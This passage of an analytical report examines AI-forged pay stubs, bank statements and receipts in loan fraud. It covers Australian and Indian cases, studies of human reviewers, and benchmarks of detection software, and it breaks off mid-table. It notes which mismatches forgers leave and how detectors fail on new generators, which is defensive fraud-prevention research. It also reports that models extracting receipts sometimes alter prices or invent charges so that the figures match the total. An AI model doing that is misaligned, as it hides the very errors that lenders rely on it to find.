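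Insiders may also have been involved. The bank first learned of the matter from two whistleblowers, who accused a lender and a mortgage broker in its private banking division of forging income statements, according to Cyber Daily's *CBA self-reports to police over AI $1bn loan fraud* (2026). If an employee is willing to approve false papers, the papers don't need to be very convincing, so better forgery adds little risk.

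Other Australian banks have similar problems. A separate investigation into a group known as the Penthouse Syndicate began with an alleged A$150 million fraud at National Australia Bank, and Information Age reported that it had expanded to Westpac and ANZ. The Nightly reported that a review Commonwealth Bank commissioned from the credit bureau Equifax suggested the suspicious borrowers were also targeting other banks.

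In September 2026, police in New South Wales charged an accounting firm, two accountants and two alleged intermediaries over loan applications worth more than A$15 million. Ell (2026) reports in *Is mortgage fraud still a threat in Australia's lending landscape?* that this brought the number of people charged in the investigation to 33. Police allege that they fabricated documents and misused stolen personal information. The allegations Ell describes do not mention AI. An accountant's involvement could make a false document more credible than an image model could, because lenders may treat the accountant as an independent source.

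On 29 September 2026, police in India arrested two brothers from Gurugram, near Delhi, who allegedly took out more than 70 online loans worth over 10 million rupees in total, or roughly 140,000 rupees per loan. Shukla (2026), in *How Gurugram Brothers Used AI To Scam Rs 1 Crore In Loans*, reports that they allegedly searched online for the identity documents of people with similar names, then used AI editing tools to alter the details on tax and voter cards. According to Bureau of AI's *Gurugram brothers arrested for allegedly using AI editing tools*, investigators have identified about 50 people who share one brother's name, Gaurav, and whose documents the pair may have misused.

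AI use is alleged in this case too. The scheme reportedly dates from 2022, when AI editing tools were much worse, so the brothers may have relied on ordinary software at first. They allegedly picked online lenders that did not require physical verification, which may have mattered more than the software they used. They also allegedly kept each loan small to avoid suspicion. The scheme came to light when a man in east Delhi found loans he had never taken out recorded against his tax number.

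The Pioneer's *Man held in Rs 1.6 crore loan fraud racket* (2026) describes a larger Indian case, in which a gang allegedly borrowed about 16 million rupees in the names of nearly 50 people. Its members allegedly changed the phone numbers linked to the victims' national identity records, then applied with the victims' real details. The police account doesn't mention AI, and the gang apparently didn't need it. If the account is right, checking the documents for signs of AI generation might have caught nothing.

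American prosecutions provide little clear evidence about AI in loan fraud. *Mortgage fraud case shows AI's fake-document risk* (Lee, 2026) discusses crimes committed earlier in the decade. Lee connects the case to AI by inferring that such documents would be easier to make today. The guilty plea by OnlyFake's operator is stronger evidence, since the site advertised its documents as AI-generated. But that case was against a seller of identity documents, and there is some doubt about how much AI the site used.

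### What the fraud costs

Most of the large sums in news reports are exposures, the amounts lenders have at stake in suspect loans. A lender loses its full exposure only if nobody repays anything and there is nothing to repossess. For example, Haigh (2026), in *Australia Signals Need to Act on Loan Fraud Seen at A$1 Billion*, reports that Commonwealth Bank's loans that relied on doctored documents may total A$1 billion. Martin reports an estimated exposure of about A$4 billion across the five biggest Australian lenders. These are mortgages, so the banks can sell the homes if borrowers default, and some borrowers who lied about their income will keep paying.

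OECD's *AI-Generated Synthetic Identities Drive Surge in Financial and Insurance Fraud*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts US lenders' exposure to synthetic identities at $3.3 billion. This figure has the same limitation, since it covers synthetic identities in general, and fraudsters were inventing those long before image models could help. The entry's summary is AI-generated.

Vendors' estimates of losses also need to be read with care. Burke and Burke give a worked example, with assumed numbers, in which a lender loses $3.6 million a year to document fraud. They also report that BCU, a credit union that uses Inscribe, prevented $5.6 million in losses from confirmed altered documents in the first nine months of 2025. This figure is more informative because the alterations were confirmed, but it is still an estimate of what BCU would have lost if it had approved the loans, and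 it includes alterations made without AI.

To calculate the cost of AI-made documents, a lender would have to know how many loans it approved because of them, how many more of those loans defaulted than otherwise would have, and how much it lost on each extra default. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans of $9,000, and 100 of the borrowers used a false pay stub. If 20 percent of them default, compared with 8 percent of similar honest borrowers, the false stubs are associated with 12 extra defaults. If the bank loses $6,000 on each, the total is $72,000, or $7.20 per loan it made. If a third of these borrowers forged a stub only because they had AI, then AI's share is about $24,000, or $2.40 per loan.

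All of these numbers are invented, and a bank with more fraud or larger loans could lose far more. But the example shows why a lender might tolerate a good deal of document fraud. A check that cost $10 per application would cost this bank more than the fraud does. The calculation leaves out what other people lose. The man in east Delhi ended up with a damaged credit score, and a borrower who exaggerates may take on payments they can't keep up.

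Official statistics are a poor measure of the cost of AI-made documents, because they usually classify fraud by the type of crime and not by the forger's tool. The US Federal Trade Commission counts reports from people who discover that somebody has taken out a loan in their name. Australia's statistics bureau asks people whether they have been victims of identity theft or scams. Neither count would include a borrower who inflates her own pay stub, because the only victim is the bank. In Britain, lenders can report false applications to Cifas, a fraud-prevention body, so its figures should include some of these cases, but a lender can report a false payslip without knowing how the applicant made it. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, has noted a rise in suspicious activity reports that mention deepfakes, but these record what banks suspect and not what they lose.

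Lenders' own accounts may not reveal much either. If Joan's bank never discovers that her pay stub was false and she stops paying after six months, it will probably record the loss as an ordinary bad debt.

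## Can loan staff recognise a false document?

Experienced loan staff may miss most AI-edited documents, according to a small study from October 2026. When they did catch one, it was because two numbers did not match, never because of how the document looked. Larger studies of receipts also suggest that looking closely is an unreliable way to find a fake, although the participants were not loan staff.

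### What three reviewers noticed

In the October study, Ren and colleagues used the files described earlier, in which AI agents had put the names of three fictitious applicants on one man's genuine financial documents. Through the freelancing website Upwork, they hired three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. Each received one applicant's package of 42 to 47 files, with instructions to review it as they would an ordinary application and note any problems, including doubts about authenticity. The reviewers knew the work was for research, but not that anyone had altered the files.

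The reviewers made 132 judgements. They marked 115 files as clear, 15 as suspicious and 2 as lacking enough information. The researchers then compared each stated concern with the original document to see whether an edit had caused it. Edits had caused the concerns in 12 of the suspicious files and both of the files marked as lacking information, or 14 of the 132 judgements (10.6 percent).

All 14 concerns were based on mismatched identifiers. In nine cases a file contained two different account numbers, and in three a taxpayer number differed between forms. In the other two, the reviewer could not match a letter confirming a balance to the brokerage statement sent with it. Reviewers caught 9 of the 23 files with internal contradictions, but only 5 of the 78 whose only contradiction was with another file. They caught none of the 31 files in which the researchers had found no contradiction.

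Someone who compared every number with every other would therefore have had grounds to question 101 files. No reviewer reported that the account numbers on the payslips differed from those on the bank statements. A lender would especially want to catch that mismatch, because the account number helps connect the wages on a payslip to the deposits on a bank statement.

No reviewer identified an edit from its appearance. Reviewers said that transactions on seven savings statements looked cropped or edited, or that the background looked inconsistent, but the bank's genuine statements have the same shaded bands and layout. Those seven count among the 14 only because the reviewers also noticed the account numbers. Reviewers found the remaining three files suspicious because of details that were also in the originals: a large transfer from a matured savings certificate, an empty brokerage account,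 and tax-form amounts that seemed to be missing digits because they were under a dollar.

Reviewers questioned 17 files, and in at least 11 of them they objected to something genuine, counting one further remark about income. An honest customer with the same papers might have had to answer the same questions.

### Why the rate may not apply to a real lender

The 10.6 percent figure comes from three people who each saw a different package, so differences in skill can't be separated from differences in the files. One person supplied all the source documents, and the same account numbers recur across files, so the 132 judgements are not independent. One reviewer reported mislabelling some results and sent a correction that changed 18 files from suspicious to clear, more than the 15 suspicious files left in the final count.

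It's hard to know how much effort the reviewers made. They earned $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, which allows between 80 seconds and four minutes per file. The researchers did not record how long the reviewers actually took. Loan staff might be more careful because they will be blamed for a bad loan, or less careful because they have a longer queue to get through.

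The study included no genuine files, so it gives no false-alarm rate. It also didn't cover a lender's other checks, such as a credit report or a call to the employer, and nobody made a lending decision. It can't show that contradictions made files easier to question, because most of the 31 files without a contradiction were credit-card statements, which may be harder to question for other reasons.

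A rate per file may also understate what a lender would catch. Joan's bank decides on her application as a whole, and one well-founded doubt about one of her documents could be enough to hold up the loan. The study pools its results, so we can't tell whether all three packages raised such a doubt. But Joan would send about half a dozen documents, which gives a forger far fewer chances to make a mistake than a package of 45.

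The edits changed identities but not amounts, so the study provides little evidence about applicants who use their own name but overstate their salary.

The paper's ethics statement says the authors are employees of Scam.ai, the detection company, though a footnote says some are independent researchers. The company benefits if human review looks weak, and only the first author judged whether each concern matched an edit. But the team left in errors that made its forgeries easier to catch, and did not claim that Scam.ai's product would have caught them. The details the reviewers noticed are more informative than their detection rate.

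### People and language models on the same receipts

*GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the previous study, compared people with AI models on 1,235 shop receipts, of which 300 were real and 935 were AI-generated. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the text of each false receipt, and GPT-Image-1 drew the receipt as a photo. Thirty people recruited online rated how realistic the receipts looked from 1 to 5, typically spending 14 seconds on each. Five language models that can read images rated appearance too, but they were also told to check the arithmetic and details such as addresses, and then to say whether the receipt was AI-generated.

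People were better than the models at seeing visual flaws. Their average score was 4.47 for real receipts and 2.60 for false ones, a gap of 1.87 points. The largest gap for any model was Claude Sonnet 4's, at 1.38. But when the researchers counted every human score of 3 or below as a verdict of "fake", two models did better than people at classifying receipts while raising few false alarms.

The study ranks them by F1, which combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flagged items that really are false). F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, so it runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high.

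| Who or what judged the receipts | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 0.975 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 0.890 |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 0.873 |
| Flagging every receipt | 100% | 100% | 0.862 |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% | 0.852 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 0.685 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 0.204 |

Grok 4 flagged about 90 percent of the genuine receipts and still scored higher than people. A rule that flagged everything would also have beaten people, because three quarters of the receipts were false and flagging any one of them was usually correct. A lender has roughly the opposite mix, with far more genuine documents than false ones. If the rates for receipts carried over to the earlier example of 200 false pay stubs among 10,000, Claude would catch 194 of the false stubs and wrongly flag 686 genuine ones, while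 Gemini would catch 161 and wrongly flag 225. Claude's F1 score would be 0.36 and Gemini's 0.55, so Gemini would rank above Claude, the reverse of their order on the receipts. People would catch 154 and wrongly flag 1,176.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the best models' lead to arithmetic. In their example, a receipt looks normal, but its prices add up to $24.74 and its printed subtotal is $24.99. Claude flagged an incorrect sum on 97.2 percent of the false receipts and Gemini on 85.9 percent.

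That explanation is plausible, but the comparison was uneven because the human participants were told to judge appearance only and were never asked whether a receipt was fake. People with a calculator and two minutes per receipt might have done much better. The results also depend on the cutoff. If a score of 4 had also counted as "fake", people would have caught 93.1 percent of the false receipts, but they would also have flagged 30.7 percent of the real ones.

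Arithmetic also seems to explain only part of the lead. The researchers estimated that without it, Claude's F1 would fall to 0.918, still well above the human score, and Gemini's to 0.840, slightly below it. Claude flagged faults in the addresses on 59.5 percent of the false receipts, some of which gave a placeholder such as "Anytown, USA". The error counts are the models' own, with no independent tally to compare them with.

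In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 members of the public directly whether photos of the kind people submit in legal disputes were real or AI-generated. The participants called 51.3 percent of the real receipts synthetic, the highest rate for any of the ten types of photo, and missed 29.1 percent of the fake ones. Across all types, they recognised only 48.5 percent of the images from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image (Nano Banana Pro) as synthetic. Slower answers were less often correct, probably because people spent longer on the images they found difficult.

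These participants could not zoom in, and few of them probably had much practice. Still, the result is a warning to lenders that staff told to watch for AI fakes may start to see them in honest applicants' papers. Even a direct comparison may not help, since people were right only 50.1 percent of the time in a side-by-side test covered by ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*.

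The models' advantage over people may not last either. Tan and colleagues tested four newer language models on the same photos. The models never classified a real image as synthetic, but on average they detected only 5.9 percent of the images generated by Nano Banana Pro.

### Do newer image models still get the sums wrong?

Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues think the errors arose because the image model drew numbers as shapes without calculating anything. Lemonnier reports that Nano Banana Pro corrects the totals when a user adds a line, which suggests that this is changing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a safety document for a later image model, describes a "thinking mode" that can reason and use software tools while making an image, so it could add up a column before drawing it.

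An image model doesn't need to do arithmetic if it can accurately copy figures it is given. *TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfully models reproduce text that a user supplies. GPT-Image-2 got 189 of 192 core facts right, and Nano Banana Pro got 191. A forger could therefore calculate the figures with a spreadsheet or a chatbot and use the image model only to draw the document.

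Image models still struggle with some mathematics. In *MathGen* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the best model tested, again Nano Banana Pro, drew only 53.7 percent of the problems correctly. But those problems involved counting objects, shading fractions, constructing angles and similar tasks, and a model could fail at all of these and still print the right total on a receipt.

Someone could settle the question by adding up the figures on each of a large set of recent fakes. In *TextRich*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) published 1,095 receipts that they made with GPT-Image-2, though they used them to test image detectors.

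Lenders should also be careful about using a model to check a document's arithmetic. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) reports that models extracting the contents of receipts and invoices sometimes change an item's price, or invent a tax charge, so that the items match the total. A model that did this during a fraud check would hide the error it was supposed to find. It would be safer to have the model copy out the figures, ordinary software add them up, and a person look at the page when the sum differs from the printed total.

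Even perfect arithmetic checks would have found nothing in the underwriters' files, where the edits had left all the amounts alone.

### Why practitioners disagree

Richard Atkinson, head of fraud and identity for Australia and New Zealand at the credit bureau Experian, said in an August interview that finding false income documents by manual review is now "nearing on impossible" (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Experian's fraud chief says AI documents 'near impossible' to detect*). He dated the change to the release of Nano Banana Pro the previous November, and said that experts could still pick up clues eight or nine months before the interview.

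Ian Pay, head of data analytics and tech at ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, said he had "yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would genuinely fool me". In ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), he advised looking for missing tax or store numbers and for paper that seems too perfect. He said AI-generated wear and tear tends to be uniform, while real receipts have odd smudges and folds.

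The two men disagree less than it appears, and both could have been right when they spoke. Pay was talking about employees' expense receipts, and the article came out on 13 November 2025, the same month as the model that Atkinson blames. By March, ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) described invoice fraud as "getting harder and harder to spot".

Neither opinion is strong evidence about detection rates. Pay could not have counted any fake receipts that fooled him, because he would have believed they were real. Atkinson cannot count the forgeries his company has missed either, and Experian sells fraud checks, which gives it a reason to be pessimistic about manual ones. Still, the tests with newer image models fit Atkinson's view better. But "near impossible" is too strong for documents that contain contradictions, since the reviewers hired by Ren and colleagues caught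 some of those.

Some guidance still recommends checking documents for visual errors. Legal & General's *Mortgage Fraud in the age of AI*, a guide for mortgage intermediaries, says that AI-generated payslips often look authentic but contain subtle errors. Finding such errors can still help a reviewer identify a fake, but their absence is much weaker evidence that a document is genuine than it was a few years ago, when forgers found them harder to avoid.

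### What a reviewer can usefully do

Reviewers' time is probably better spent comparing facts across documents than studying fonts. For Joan's application, that means writing down the name, address, employer and account number from each document and looking for differences, then checking that the net pay on each stub appears as a deposit and that the year-to-date totals and running balances add up. Most of this is tedious, and the three underwriters missed most of the mismatches they could have found, so it could help to have software make the comparisons and a person judge any discrepancies.

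Many mismatches will be innocent. Applicants move house and have several accounts, and one document may show the last four digits of an account number while another shows only two. National Mortgage Professional's *AI-Generated Paystubs and Bank Statements Are Creating A New Mortgage Underwriting Risk* also lists payroll corrections, banking delays and clerical mistakes, and recommends treating a suspicious detail as a reason to review the file, not as proof of wrongdoing. Nobody has measured how often this kind of comparison would flag honest applicants. A sensible response to a mismatch is to ask Joan about it. If her answer is important and hard to believe, the lender can contact her employer or bank.

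Some firms ask for more documents so that they have more to compare. One law firm told Mortgage Solutions (*AI fakes leave lenders vulnerable, experts warn*, 2026) that it requests an exhaustive range of papers about the source of a client's funds. This gives a careless forger more chances to make a mistake. But the underwriters usually missed contradictions between files, and honest applicants have to find the extra papers too. Asking for more documents may make sense for a house purchase but be excessive for Joan's $9,000 loan.

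Matching details across documents, like a convincing pay stub, are evidence of honesty only to the extent that forgers fail to produce them. The forgers in the underwriter study could have removed the cues behind all 14 concerns by choosing one new value for each identifier and using it everywhere, though reviewers might then have found other reasons for doubt.

Agreement between an applicant's documents is also weak evidence that they are genuine, because the same person supplied them all. If an applicant put her own name on a better-paid colleague's papers, they would still match each other, and comparing them would not show the bank what she earns.

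## Can software recognise a false document?

Software can recognise many false documents if it was trained on similar ones, but it often fails on forgeries made with tools that weren't covered in its training. In published tests, results range from near-perfect to no better than guessing. Most of the test images were receipts, forms, identity cards and other pictures of text, so the results are only a rough guide to how well a lender's software would do on bank statements and pay stubs.

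### Four kinds of evidence

Pixel forensics looks for statistical irregularities in an image. A camera's sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise across a photo, and JPEG compression, the usual way to shrink photo files, leaves a regular grid of blocks. If Joan pastes new digits over the pay on her stub, the noise or grid there may not match the rest of the image. Other detectors search for patterns that image models leave in everything they generate. Most detectors are now neural networks that learn from genuine and false examples, so even their developers may not know exactly which patterns the networks use.

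A native PDF gives software more to inspect, including which fonts the file contains, which program produced it and whether somebody saved it again later. The software can compare these details with an issuer fingerprint, a record of how the bank or employer named in the document normally builds its files.

Consistency rules check a document's contents rather than its appearance. The software reads the text, adds up the columns, recalculates running balances and compares names and account numbers across an application. These are the comparisons recommended earlier for reviewers, and they will also miss false documents that agree with each other.

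A lender or its software supplier can also compare each file with files it has received before. If two applicants send bank statements with the same purchases on the same days but different names, at least one statement is almost certainly false, even if neither shows signs of editing. This method works better against documents made from templates than against AI-generated ones. It requires a large store of customers' documents, which outside researchers rarely have, so its error rates are hard to establish.

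A screenshot or a scanned printout doesn't keep the original PDF's fonts, revisions and metadata, so software can't check the original file's structure. It can still apply consistency rules if the text is legible. Matching can still find repeated transactions or layouts, but not an exact copy of a file.

Pixel traces usually survive changes to an image, but in a weaker form. Das and colleagues note that high-quality reprinting and lamination can suppress some of them on identity cards. *Venus-DeFakerOne* tests its detector, DeFakerOne, on images altered in common ways, including JPEG compression and resizing, both of which a screenshot often involves. On a mixture of faces, scenes, documents and other pictures, accuracy fell from 91.8 percent for unchanged images to averages of 76.2 percent after compression at various strengths and 69.2 percent after resizing.

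### One changed number

In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors could find a single false number on a genuine page. They took 4,061 images of receipts and forms in nine languages from four public collections and used two commercial image models to replace one number in each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made about 90 percent of the edits. The median edit covered 0.92 percent of the image. The researchers inspected every result and kept only those that looked legible and realistic.

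They then ran three detectors on 812 of the forgeries and 812 genuine images, without training the detectors on this material. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine image. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | How it works | AUC reported by its developers | AUC on AIForge-Doc |
|---|---|---|---|
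| TruFor | Searches any kind of image for breaks in its noise pattern and other signs of editing | 0.96 | 0.751 |
| DocTamper | Searches documents for signs of older, non-AI editing | 0.98 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose AI model, asked whether any number had been altered | None | 0.509 |

GPT-4o's result was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. DocTamper's training on documents helped little because AI edits lack the breaks in texture and spacing that copying and pasting leaves. On a second version of AIForge-Doc, with forgeries made by OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2, TruFor's AUC fell to about 0.60. DocTamper's rose slightly to about 0.59 but was still close to guessing.

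The gap between TruFor's two scores in the table has at least two possible causes, the type of image and the editing method. The developers' test used photographs edited by older methods, while AIForge-Doc contains documents edited by AI. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two effects. TruFor's score also seemed to depend on which AI model made the forgery. It was 0.778 for Gemini's forgeries and 0.521 for Ideogram's, though only 85 of the test forgeries came from Ideogram.

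Some real edits may be easier to find than those in AIForge-Doc, where every pixel outside the edited box is unchanged. Vinogradov found that image models often damaged parts of an identity card that he had not asked them to alter. Arithmetic could also have exposed some of the AIForge-Doc forgeries. Most of the 1,000 Indonesian receipts had a changed price or total, and the researchers did not adjust the other figures to match. But in the largest collection, they mostly changed telephone numbers and addresses, which would not conflict with anything else on a receipt.

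The corresponding author works for Scam.ai, the detection company behind the underwriter study, but the test is easy to describe and other researchers can repeat it.

### Why the usual threshold fails

AUC measures how well a detector ranks images or pixels. To use the detector, a lender also has to choose a threshold, the score above which it treats an image or pixel as suspicious. A detector that ranks well can still be useless if the threshold is wrong.

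In *DocForge-Bench*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on eight collections of forged documents and other images of text, running each detector as its developers had published it. These detectors give every pixel a score between 0 and 1, and developers usually treat scores above 0.5 as forged. The detectors' average AUC for ranking forged pixels above genuine ones ranged from 0.58 to 0.85. But at the usual threshold, the areas that many of them marked often bore little relation to the actual edits. No detector met the researchers' modest standard for reliability, an F1 score of at least 0.3 on six of the eight collections.

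Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the small size of the edits. The median forgery altered between 0.27 and 4.17 percent of the image, depending on the collection. In the photograph collections that developers normally use, the altered area is typically 10 to 30 percent.

Suppose a forger has changed 5,000 pixels in a scan of a million, and a detector marks 200,000 pixels as suspicious, including all 5,000 forged ones. Only 2.5 percent of the marked pixels are forged, so a reviewer would see a fifth of the page highlighted and learn very little. Marking 200,000 pixels could be quite accurate on a photograph with 150,000 altered pixels.

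Small edits can't be the whole explanation. Where a new threshold improved the results, it was between 0.02 and 0.15, so the detector had been marking too few pixels at 0.5. In the example above, the detector marks too many and would need a higher threshold. Some detectors seem to mark too much of a document, while others seem to give everything on an unfamiliar document a low score. A lender would have to find out which fault its software has.

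Resetting a threshold takes little data. One detector's F1 on a collection of realistic forgeries rose from 0.104 to 0.255 with ten sample images, and to 0.319 with 200. But the researchers tried this on only eight combinations of detector and collection, and they chose most of them because improvement looked likely. In some of the others, the new threshold made the results worse.

The threshold may matter less once a detector has learned from similar documents. The *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026) describes an entry to a competition on finding forged text. The team retrained one of the DocForge-Bench detectors on the competition's images, then measured how well the areas the detector marked overlapped the real edits, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was highest, at 0.579, with a threshold of 0.40, and fell only to 0.561 at 0.20 and 0.548 at 0.90. The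 comparison used only forged images, so it doesn't show how many genuine documents the detector would wrongly flag at each threshold.

DocForge-Bench has a similar gap. It measures whether a detector can find the altered pixels in a forged image, but does not yet address a lender's first question, whether the image is suspicious at all. Most of its forgeries also come from older editing methods.

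### Are documents harder than photographs?

AI-generated documents appear to be harder to detect than AI-generated photographs, even when the same model produces both. Fu and colleagues found this in the pilot for a larger benchmark called AIGDoc, using the regenerated photos described earlier. They started with 545 originals of documents and 545 of ordinary scenes, and used the same settings and file format for both groups.

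All six detectors had a lower AUC on documents than on scenes, and the average fell from about 0.77 to 0.70. With each detector's threshold set to wrongly flag 5 percent of the genuine images, the best one caught 72.7 percent of the false scenes but only 59.4 percent of the false documents. The document figure is an average over ten ways of regenerating the pictures, with rates ranging from 23 to 95 percent. The lowest rates were for pictures that the model had changed only slightly.

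A likely reason is that documents are mostly blank. A model that regenerates a street scene leaves small changes almost everywhere, but in a regenerated letter most of the visible changes are around characters, lines and stamps. Blank paper is also a good place to hide an ordinary edit. *Efficient Document Tampering Localization with Multi-Level Discrepancy Features and Unified DCT-Quantization Embedding* (Dhouib, 2026) reports very poor results on edits made against a blank background and then processed to conceal the traces.

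The right threshold also depends on the amount of text. To keep false alarms at 5 percent, one detector in the pilot needed a threshold of 0.779 for regions without text and 0.214 for regions full of text. A lender that used 0.5 for every document would probably raise too many false alarms on sparse documents, such as a short letter from an employer, and miss forgeries on dense ones, such as bank statements.

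Detectors may do better if they examine each field separately. *Field-Localized Forgery Detection for Digital Identity Documents* (2026) compares two approaches on identity cards with a false portrait, false text or both. A detector trained from scratch on whole cards had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. One that first located the fields and then examined each one had an AUC between 0.83 and 0.93. Locating the fields should be easier on identity cards than on pay stubs, because cards of the same type have the same layout.

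### Detectors trained on AI-made text

Most of the detectors described so far were trained on few or no AI-made documents. Their failures show that a lender shouldn't download one and expect it to work, but they don't show that the task is impossible. Detectors with suitable training do much better.

Fu and colleagues tested detectors on the full AIGDoc benchmark, which has 17 test sets covering 13 methods of generating or editing documents. Half of the images in each set are genuine, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The best of nine existing detectors averaged 70.2 percent. The researchers' own detector averaged 69.5 percent when they trained it on ordinary photographs and showed it only the centre of each image. Showing it the region with the most text instead raised the average to 79.1 percent, and training it on 46,000 photos of documents raised it to 85.3 percent. This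 training raised accuracy from 59.7 to 83.9 percent on documents that GPT-Image-2 generated from scratch.

These gains are encouraging because the detector must have learned something that applies beyond the fakes it was trained on. The researchers made those fakes by passing genuine documents through one component of an older image model, and none came from the models in the test.

Researchers have also built much larger training sets. Qu, Zhong and colleagues used dozens of generators to make almost 800,000 false images of text in 108 categories (*Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image*, CVPR computer-vision conference, 2026). Their detector classifies each image as genuine, wholly generated or partly edited, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. It was right 93.2 percent of the time on new images from the generators and categories it had trained on. Seven older detectors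 scored almost as well after the researchers retrained them on the same images, which suggests that the training data matters more than the detector's design.

DeFakerOne was trained on even more data: 12.5 million examples, including about 2.3 million private document images from Ant Group, the Chinese financial-technology company that developed it. Its most striking result is 95.77 percent accuracy on images generated by GPT-Image-2, on which several other detectors scored below 51 percent.

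That figure deserves less weight than its two decimal places suggest. The detector classified 68 of 71 images correctly, and only roughly 14 of the 71 were documents. All the images seem to be AI-generated. If so, the test did not measure how often the detector flags genuine images as false, and a detector that called everything false would have scored 100 percent.

DeFakerOne's results on seven older collections of forged text are more informative. It averaged 87.4 percent, compared with 62.4 percent for the next best detector. It scored over 99 percent on three of the collections, but 74.9 percent on one and 54.9 percent on another. It had been trained on other images from some of the collections where it scored best. Its lowest score was on a collection of shop fronts and signs, which matter little to a lender.

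### Would they work on new generators and real bank statements?

Detection software performs worse when forgers use tools missing from its training data. Qu and colleagues measured this by withholding some generators and image categories from training, and by having people make 12,000 forgeries with four commercial apps.

| Test images | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Familiar generators and categories | 93.2% |
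| Familiar generators, new categories | 94.0% |
| New generators, familiar categories | 80.8% |
| New generators and new categories | 67.9% |
| Forgeries that people made with commercial apps | 61.7% |

The detector performed no worse when only the category of image was new, which suggests that one trained on invoices could still work on pay stubs. Its performance fell when the generator was new, and fell most on forgeries from the apps. Qu and colleagues think this is because the apps use their own models and process the results in ways that hide the traces. The detector also became much worse at locating edits, with its F1 falling from 0.836 on familiar material to 0.123 on forgeries from the apps. The apps may be the most realistic part of the test, because an applicant who wants to change one figure is more likely to open a phone app than to run a research model.

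The AIGDoc results show a similar weakness. The detector trained on documents was right more than 90 percent of the time for most generators, but only about 60 percent for Google's Nano Banana 2.

It did even worse on images of documents that had never been on paper, such as electronic invoices. Accuracy was 65.6 percent when the image model Qwen-Image-Edit had changed a field and 50.0 percent when Nano Banana 2 had. One of the existing detectors had an AUC of 0.0 on the Nano Banana 2 edits, meaning that it ranked practically every genuine file as more suspicious than every false one. The genuine and false files must therefore differ in some consistent way that the detector scores in the wrong direction. Retraining could presumably reverse this, but the detector might then depend on an accidental difference in how the researchers prepared the files.

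These results matter because many bank statements are electronic from the start, and a screenshot of one is more like the images in AIGDoc's hardest tests than like a photo of a crumpled receipt. Pixel forensics would not help detect changes an AI agent had made to the text of a native PDF.

None of these studies gives a separate result for bank statements or pay stubs, probably in part because such documents are private. Researchers also lack a large public collection of document forgeries made by people, which would be slow and expensive to create, according to *Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline* (2026). The paper introduces a set of about 2.8 million genuine and automatically altered images, designed to imitate how people choose places where an edit will blend in. A detector trained on this set improved on earlier results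 but still located human-made edits poorly.

Detection companies may do better than the academic tests suggest, since they receive real applications to train on and can keep updating their products. DeFakerOne's developers collect the images it gets wrong, generate more like them and retrain it. This is a sensible response to new generators, but forgers can use each new one before the detector has been retrained.

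A lender could learn more from testing a detector on its own files than from any published figure. The lender would need genuine documents from its usual issuers and forgeries made with tools newer than the detector, and would have to count false alarms as well as detections. Using only past fraud cases would make the test too easy, because those forgeries have already been caught.

### Comparing a PDF with its issuer's other files

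The PDF check with the most impressive result compares a file with genuine ones from the same issuer. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* describes a test from October 2026 on artificial sick-leave certificates from two invented issuers. The software first recorded each issuer's usual fonts, PDF-creation program, number of revisions and other details from genuine certificates. The researchers then tested it on 60 new genuine certificates and on forgeries of each, made using six methods.

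The software flagged all 300 forgeries made with five of the methods and none of the genuine certificates. Those five methods represented forgers who left their editor's traces in place or restored only the metadata. The software missed all 60 forgeries made with the sixth method, which represented a forger who knew the issuer's fingerprint and matched it.

This success depended on the fingerprint. When the researchers ran the same checks with general rules instead, every file received the same score, whether genuine or forged. For example, the general rules mistook one issuer's signing revisions for tampering.

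Still, 300 out of 300 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The files in each group were so alike that they all received the same verdict, so there were effectively about ten tests, five methods for each of two issuers. Many forgeries also scored only a little above the threshold for flagging, and raising it by ten points on the 100-point scale would have cut the detection rate to 60 percent. The researchers say that the test doesn't estimate real-world rates.

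The method should work well for statements from a large bank, which a lender receives every day. It would be harder to use for payslips from a dental practice with six employees, unless the practice uses a common payroll program. The fingerprint also goes out of date whenever the issuer changes its software, and the check will flag genuine files until someone updates the fingerprint. An honest applicant might trigger a false alarm by combining three statements into a single PDF. An issuer's digital signature would be stronger evidence than any of these traces, but many files don't have one.

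A fingerprint also cannot reveal a false statement that the issuer's own system produced. If Joan's employer agreed to enter a higher salary in the payroll software, the resulting PDF would be normal.

### How many flagged files are genuine?

Even a fairly good detector can produce more false alarms than detections, because most applicants are honest. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 files, of which 5 percent are false, and uses a detector that performs like the best one in AIGDoc's pilot, which catches 59.4 percent of false documents and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine ones. The detector would catch 297 false files and wrongly flag 475 genuine ones, so about 38 percent of the flagged files would be false. If only 1 percent of the files were false, the same detector would catch about 59 and wrongly flag 495, and the share would fall to about 11 percent.

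| | 5% of files are false | 1% of files are false |
|---|---|---|
| False files | 500 | 100 |
| False files flagged | 297 | 59 |
| False files missed | 203 | 41 |
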